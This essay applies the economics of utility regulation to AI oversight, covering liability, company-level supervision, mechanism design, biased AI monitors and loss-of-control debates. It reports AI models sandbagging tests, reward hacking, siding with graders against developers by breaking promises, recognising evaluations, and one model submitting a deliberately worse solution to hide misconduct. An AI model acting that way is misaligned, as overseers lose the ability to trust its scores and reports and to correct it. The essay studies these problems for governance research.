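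João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2025) study how to regulate AI when developers and the rest of society hold different beliefs about its risks. If officials thought the chance of an accident was 10 per cent and the developer thought it was 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be ten times the damage to make the developer as careful as officials want. For an accident that caused $10 billion in damage, the penalty would be $100 billion. If the developer were right about the risk, that penalty would discourage a useful product.

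*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their work, found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself. If tests are cheap, combining them with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when the law limits how much a developer must pay. The third developer in the table could learn of the risk by testing before release. Such testing works less well if the danger arises earlier, during internal use, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

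The fourth developer understands the risk but would go bankrupt before paying for most of the damage. The largest AI companies could pay $10 billion in damages but not trillions, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. A regulator could require developers that choose secrecy to carry insurance. But the insurer would want to inspect the models and would have the same difficulty judging them, so some transparency has to be compulsory for the largest harms.

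### Company-level rules and licensed private regulators

A regulator also has to decide whether its rules apply to models or to companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Their approach would regulate a developer because of its own characteristics, such as a very large research budget, rather than because one model had used a certain amount of computing.

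Anthropic's figures strengthen the case for company-level supervision, because a rule that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Supervising the company can also cover internal use, security and research without waiting for a product launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* took this approach, assessing companies rather than particular models. METR designed the exercise to run periodically instead of before each release.

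A developer could avoid a spending threshold by moving research to a partner company or classifying it as something else. A follower that copied the leader's methods cheaply might stay below the threshold and still build a dangerous model. A company-level rule therefore works best for the largest developers, with separate rules for particular models or uses.

Governments may not have enough experts to do this work themselves. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators. The government would set the results it wanted, and each developer would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay experts more than the civil service does.

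Developers may prefer a lenient regulator. The government is supposed to prevent leniency by withdrawing the licences of regulators that fail to deliver the required results, so it needs to measure those results. It can do this for frequent harms, such as fraud or privacy breaches. But when disasters are rare, a careless regulator may have a clean record for years, much as a utility can neglect safety for a whole price-cap period without an accident.

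### One developer and no peers

Competition among private regulators also requires several developers. If one developer dominates the market, every regulator depends on the same customer, and a regulator that loses that customer could go out of business. The government could assign the regulator instead of letting the developer choose. That would protect the regulator's independence but remove the competition that was supposed to make regulators efficient.

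Dominance would also remove the comparisons that yardstick competition depends on. Suppose three developers of similar size spend 4, 10 and 12 per cent of their computing on safety. The first may have found a method that needs less computing, but the regulator would have reason to ask why its figure is so low. If the first were the only developer, the regulator would have no obvious reason to think 4 per cent was too little.

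METR's assessment shows that supervisors can learn more about a developer when they can compare it with others. Including other developers' models lowered the estimated acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4 and raised the possibility that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, METR could have compared it only with its own earlier progress, which METR notes may have been unusually slow.

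Developers a few months behind the leader could provide some comparisons, but not for abilities that only the leader's models have. The regulator could also compare teams within the dominant developer, though the company would control that evidence. It could examine developers abroad if their governments cooperated, but rival governments might refuse to share what they know.

### Expertise inside the companies

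A supervisor who cannot interpret a developer's records gains little from them. Anthropic lists expertise as the first thing an evaluator needs, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. Most people with recent experience training a frontier model work for a frontier developer, so the supervisor has to recruit from the companies it oversees or learn from them.

METR disclosed that a member of its assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Even without wrongdoing, the prospect of such offers can make a supervisor more lenient, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model of capture. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would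 probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

METR notes that criticising redactions could affect companies' willingness to give it access again. It still criticised the August report, but outsiders cannot tell whether concern about losing access led it to soften anything.

More money would help with some of this. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can pay for more than a few investigators. A government could fund its supervisors by charging developers a fee, as many states do with utilities, so that the budget wouldn't depend on any one company's goodwill.

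Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, recommends publishing the evidence behind an assessment so that outside scientists can form their own views. More experts could then contribute, incompetent or overly friendly evaluators would be easier to spot, and developers could learn from one another's safety methods. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. Less than six weeks after she published her article, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's report.

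The shortage of expertise would be worse if one developer dominated. Supervisors can now hire people trained at one company to examine another. With a single frontier developer, almost everyone qualified to examine its newest systems would be a current or former employee.

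## When the regulated party is an AI system

Supervising an AI system raises much the same problem as supervising a utility. The supervisor, whether a developer, a customer or a government agency, has to direct an optimizer it only partly understands. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers build AI agents to achieve objectives given the actions and information available, which is also how economists model firms. But the methods developers use can make a system behave differently than economic theory predicts.

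### A firm and a system compared

| | Utility | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Mostly profit | Partly unknown, even to its developer |
| Penalties | Fines and rejected costs | Restriction, retraining or shutdown |
| Freedom to refuse | Can turn down terms that lose money | None by default, though it may underperform |
| Speed | Managers work at human speed | Can act faster than people can review |
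| Changing its aims | A regulator can change only what is profitable | Retraining may change what the system pursues |
| Repeated tests | Each firm has one history | Copies can face the same situation many times |
| Inspection | Accounts, documents and testimony | Also its written reasoning and some internal activity |

In the waterworks example, the regulator could calculate the firm's information rent only because it knew the firm wanted profit. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that people bring their own values to a contract, while an AI system has only the objective its developers program. Conflicts arise because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly. This account fits a program with a written objective better than a modern language model, whose training first rewards it for predicting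 text and then for many other kinds of behaviour. Such a model may end up pursuing something its developers never wrote down.

Fines work on firms because firms want money. An AI system owns nothing, so any fine falls on its developer or user. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that giving a system its own financial interest could make matters worse by creating a conflict with the person it works for. Many failures also come from incompetence, which better incentives don't fix. For example, a customer service agent may give wrong information in an unfamiliar situation. A supervisor can still restrict a system or shut it down, but threatening to do so deters only a system that takes the threat into account.

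A regulator has to leave a firm a rent because the firm could otherwise refuse to operate. This reason doesn't apply to an AI model, because a developer can run it without offering it anything. But the developer still can't be sure that the model is doing as well as it could.

An AI system can act much faster than its regulator. An American rate case takes about ten months, while an AI agent could take thousands of actions in an afternoon. Kolt adds that people would struggle to monitor systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways.

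The supervisor also has advantages over a utility regulator. To learn how regulation affected power plants, Cicala had to compare similar plants. A developer can run two copies of the same model that differ in a single respect and compare what they do. It can also retrain a model, whereas a commission cannot remove shareholders' desire for profit. The developer can read some of the model's reasoning too, though a model may act on a belief without writing it down.

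### Hidden preferences and hidden abilities

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator knows what the firm wants and is uncertain only about its costs. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends this kind of theory to a supervisor who knows neither what an AI system prefers nor what it can do. These "preferences" need only be a pattern of consistent choices. Because the system also acts after it reports, the rules must make it best for the system both to report honestly and to obey.

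A "report" here can be anything the supervisor observes before deciding how much freedom to allow, such as a test score or a record of past behaviour. The model assumes that a system can hide an ability, for example by failing a hard test on purpose, but can't fake one. Similarly, an efficient waterworks can waste money to look inefficient, but an inefficient one can't match its costs.

Suppose an AI system decides how much a waterworks spends on each repair. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the system can observe it. The system tends to overspend by a fixed sum, called its bias. The supervisor can set a spending limit and wants to minimise the average squared error, so large mistakes matter much more than small ones.

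If the bias is $40,000, the best limit is $60,000. The system then overspends by $40,000 on each repair that needs less than $20,000, and spends $60,000, their average need, on each of the others. A more biased system needs a tighter limit, since the best limit for a bias of only $10,000 is $90,000.

Now suppose the supervisor is equally likely to have either of two systems. The weaker one can't manage repairs that cost more than $80,000, while the stronger one can manage any. The table shows two possibilities, in thousands of dollars.

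| | Weaker system's bias | Stronger system's bias | Best limit for the weaker | Best limit for the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger system is less biased | 40 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| The stronger system is more biased | 10 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

If the stronger system is less biased, the supervisor can set a hard test and promise a limit of $90,000 to a system that passes and $60,000 to one that fails. The stronger system has no reason to fail on purpose, because failing would bring a tighter limit. The weaker one would do better under the looser limit but can't pass. The supervisor therefore does as well as if it had known from the start which system it had. Without the test, it would have to set a single limit of about $71,000 for both, and the average squared error would be 12 per cent higher.

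If the stronger system is more biased, the supervisor would like to set a limit of $60,000 for a system that passes the test and $80,000 for one that fails. But the stronger system would then have a reason to fail on purpose, to get the higher limit. A better test won't help, because the stronger system can obtain any terms meant for the weaker one. The supervisor's best policy is to ignore the test and set a single limit of about $71,000.

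Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of systems. If bias first rises and then falls as ability increases, the best policy sets the same limit for all systems of middling ability and relaxes it for systems that can prove they are extremely capable.

The second case is a warning for AI companies, whose safety policies generally require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If those safeguards restrict what a model may do, a model has more freedom if it scores lower on tests of those abilities. Bergemann and colleagues take the relationship between ability and bias as given, and a supervisor who misjudges that relationship could loosen the limits on the systems that most need them.

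A system can behave as the theory predicts without understanding any of this. If developers retrain or withdraw systems when they detect misconduct, the systems that remain may be those whose misconduct is hardest to detect.

Sometimes tests can't separate systems because the systems are all equally capable. The best limit then depends as much on the supervisor's uncertainty as on the average bias. A system known to overspend by $30,000 should get a limit of $70,000, and so should one equally likely to overspend by $6,000 or $42,000, even though its average bias is only $24,000. Under some assumptions about how biases vary, Bergemann and colleagues find that reducing bias makes it more valuable to reduce uncertainty about the bias, and vice versa. A supervisor can give a less biased system more freedom, and then has more to gain from knowing how the system will use it.

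### Free rewards and biased monitors

A regulator pays an information rent with customers' money, but a developer can raise a reward in training without spending anything. Bergemann and colleagues show that if several AI systems hold different beliefs about one another, a supervisor can in principle obtain any behaviour the systems are capable of by scoring each one's reports against the others' and making the rewards large enough. They offer this as a theoretical benchmark because it relies on demanding assumptions about the systems' beliefs and reasoning.

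They also consider a weaker AI system that monitors a stronger one. The monitor can see the stronger system's bias but has a bias of its own, like a regulator who has begun to favour the industry. In the repair example, suppose the monitor would prefer to overspend by $10,000 and the stronger system has a bias of either $30,000 or zero.

If the chance that the stronger system is biased is below about 9 per cent, the supervisor does best to let the monitor only approve or block the system. Between about 9 and 12 per cent, the supervisor should let the monitor choose the range of permitted spending. Above about 12 per cent, it should let the monitor set the system's rewards. A monitor with more power can correct the stronger system more precisely, but it corrects towards its own preferences.

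The supervisor can do better by limiting the monitor to a menu of rewards designed so that the monitor's best choice is to report the stronger system's bias honestly. This works even if the supervisor knows only roughly how biased the monitor might be. Laffont and Tirole solved a similar problem by rewarding an inspector for proof that a firm's costs were low.

All these results assume that the supervisor sets the rules once and keeps to them. In practice, it would probably revise them after seeing how a system performed, which could bring back the ratchet effect.

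### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A supervisor can reward only what it can describe and measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions in training, with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker should do and receive in every possible situation. Real contracts fall well short because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

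Oakland's cable television franchise was also incomplete, and the city had to renegotiate it. Developers likewise expect to revise a reward function as they learn more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a powerful system might withhold information that would lead people to change its reward.

Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. If someone agrees to sell 100 pounds of peas for $200, both sides understand that the buyer does not have to pay for rotten ones. The prudence test in utility regulation relies on a similar shared sense of what is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building AI systems that can work out implied terms the way people do.

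Today's language models have learned a lot about human customs from their training text, so they can often recognise terms that are implied but not stated in an instruction. But a system that recognises an implied term may still not follow it.

### Models that side with their grader

During training, an automated grader usually scores a model's answers. The developers design it to reward what they want, so a model that follows the grader normally behaves like one that follows the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

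The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

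| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. It sometimes broke its promise even when it acknowledged, in its written reasoning, the conflict with its developers' wishes.

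In a wider set of 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Their choices between other authorities changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to instructions in general. An open-weight OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

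These results come from a training run for capabilities, with no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The documents may also have affected more than beliefs about the grader. Both copies of the early version broke far fewer promises after reading the documents, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty, so the comparison between the two copies is more informative than either figure alone.

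The Averch–Johnson effect is similar, because the firm responds to the profit formula rather than the commission's aim. But a utility wants profit before any commission regulates it, and the formula only changes which actions are profitable. By contrast, training an AI model against a grader can itself strengthen the model's tendency to seek the grader's approval.

Correcting a flawed rule may therefore work less well for an AI developer than for a utility commission. A utility has no reason to buy extra capital once a new formula stops rewarding it. But a model trained against a particular kind of misconduct may learn only that graders penalise it in that setting. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model could misbehave again where it expects no grader or a careless one. Economists, by contrast, can at least predict what an unregulated utility would do.

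### Tests that a system can recognise

A test predicts how a system will behave in use only if the test doesn't change that behaviour. Abito found that utilities also behave differently under review, using fuel less efficiently during rate cases than afterwards. A commission can allow for the difference because it knows when a rate case is open, but an AI supervisor may not know whether a system has recognised a test.

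Bergemann and colleagues cite research that found frontier models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can tell the two apart when asked, but rarely states a belief that it is being tested when the tests are more realistic. A supervisor who relied on the model's written reasoning could therefore miss that belief.

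This problem shaped the o3 experiment. Højmark and colleagues had seen models side with users in a stated conflict between users and graders because the models took the conflict to be a test. They trained the beliefs into the models partly to avoid this. They chose their examples of this behavior for illustration, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has studied whether models deliberately underperform. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm CMS, reports that models could sometimes do so when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. Højmark and colleagues describe a later case that comes closer to spontaneous underperformance. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct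 answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution to avoid suspicion. The model was hiding misconduct rather than an ability, but its score still understated what it could have submitted.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could deteriorate as AI systems take on longer tasks with more autonomy. It describes three kinds of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Audits are less reliable when a model can recognise them, so supervisors have to rely more on finding problems after release.

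### Whether smarter agents are harder to control

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that greater intelligence makes an agent much harder to control. He is responding to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, some of them come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control of society.

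Hanson treats this as a claim about principals, who delegate tasks, and agents, who carry them out. Economists have studied that relationship at length, usually with models that assume perfectly rational agents, and still find that agents gain only modest rents. Problems grow when an agent's actions are hidden, when results are noisy or when few other agents can do the job, but Hanson knows of no finding that they grow with intelligence alone. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom, and suspects that the child would be better off with more capable advisers. In his view, the burden of proof is on people who think AI is radically different.

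In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that this theory can't settle the matter. They argued that Christiano's scenario needs only ordinary rents, because AI systems could accumulate influence and use it later. The theory measures how much an agent gains but doesn't cover what it does with the gains. It also doesn't help much with sudden accidents. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, while the fear about advanced AI is that a system will do something nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson could find only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract.

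They concluded only that the theory is consistent with Christiano's view, not that it supports it. They thought new models could help estimate how much influence AI systems might gain. Hanson considers such objections too general, since critics can say of any theory that its assumptions are unproven. He has asked for a concrete model in which a gap in intelligence produces very large losses.

Losses in the usual models are modest largely because the principal has alternatives. A town that understands a waterworks' terms can refuse them, so it never ends up worse off than it would be without the waterworks. The supervisor in the model of Bergemann and colleagues doesn't know what the system can do, but it can forbid any action, and the ban always holds. In the repair example, the supervisor could require the system to spend exactly $50,000 on every job, so the system's bias would make no difference.

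Hanson's argument is therefore strongest where people can restrict a system reliably or do without it, and weaker where the system could get around its restrictions. Competition can also make it harder to do without the system. Christiano points out that if a neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers, a child king may have to rely on advice he can't understand.

### Overseers who cannot follow the system

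The young monarch could at least ask other adults to judge the advisers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly comparable minds, so that people can follow the reasons for a decision, judge the results and object.

Central bank staff know more about monetary policy than most legislators do, but a central bank publishes its reasoning, its leaders answer questions from the legislature, and politicians can eventually replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Extra checks help less, however, if they tend to miss the same problems. If three checks each miss a fifth of serious problems, fewer than one problem in 100 gets past all three when they fail independently, but one in five does when they all miss the same ones.

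Rost argues that a very large gap in ability would make the checks fail together, because each needs somebody who can judge the system's performance independently. His main case is an AI system that governs people rather than one that people regulate, but he expects the same failure wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system.

The argument is conceptual, and it doesn't show how large the gap would have to be. Commissions have regulated utilities for more than a century despite knowing less than the utilities' managers. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a computer program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, although the program's maker kept its method secret. Disclosure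 would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help with reasoning too complex for anyone to follow.

AI monitors might supply some of the missing ability. But if developers build the monitors with the same methods as the monitored system, both may have the same flaws, and the checks could again fail together.

Overseers don't always need to follow an AI system's reasoning to judge its results. An inspector can test water at the tap without knowing how to run a treatment works. Judging by results depends on their appearing soon enough to act on, and on a measure that the system can't influence. Rost doubts that overseers could count on such a measure if the system understood it better than they did.
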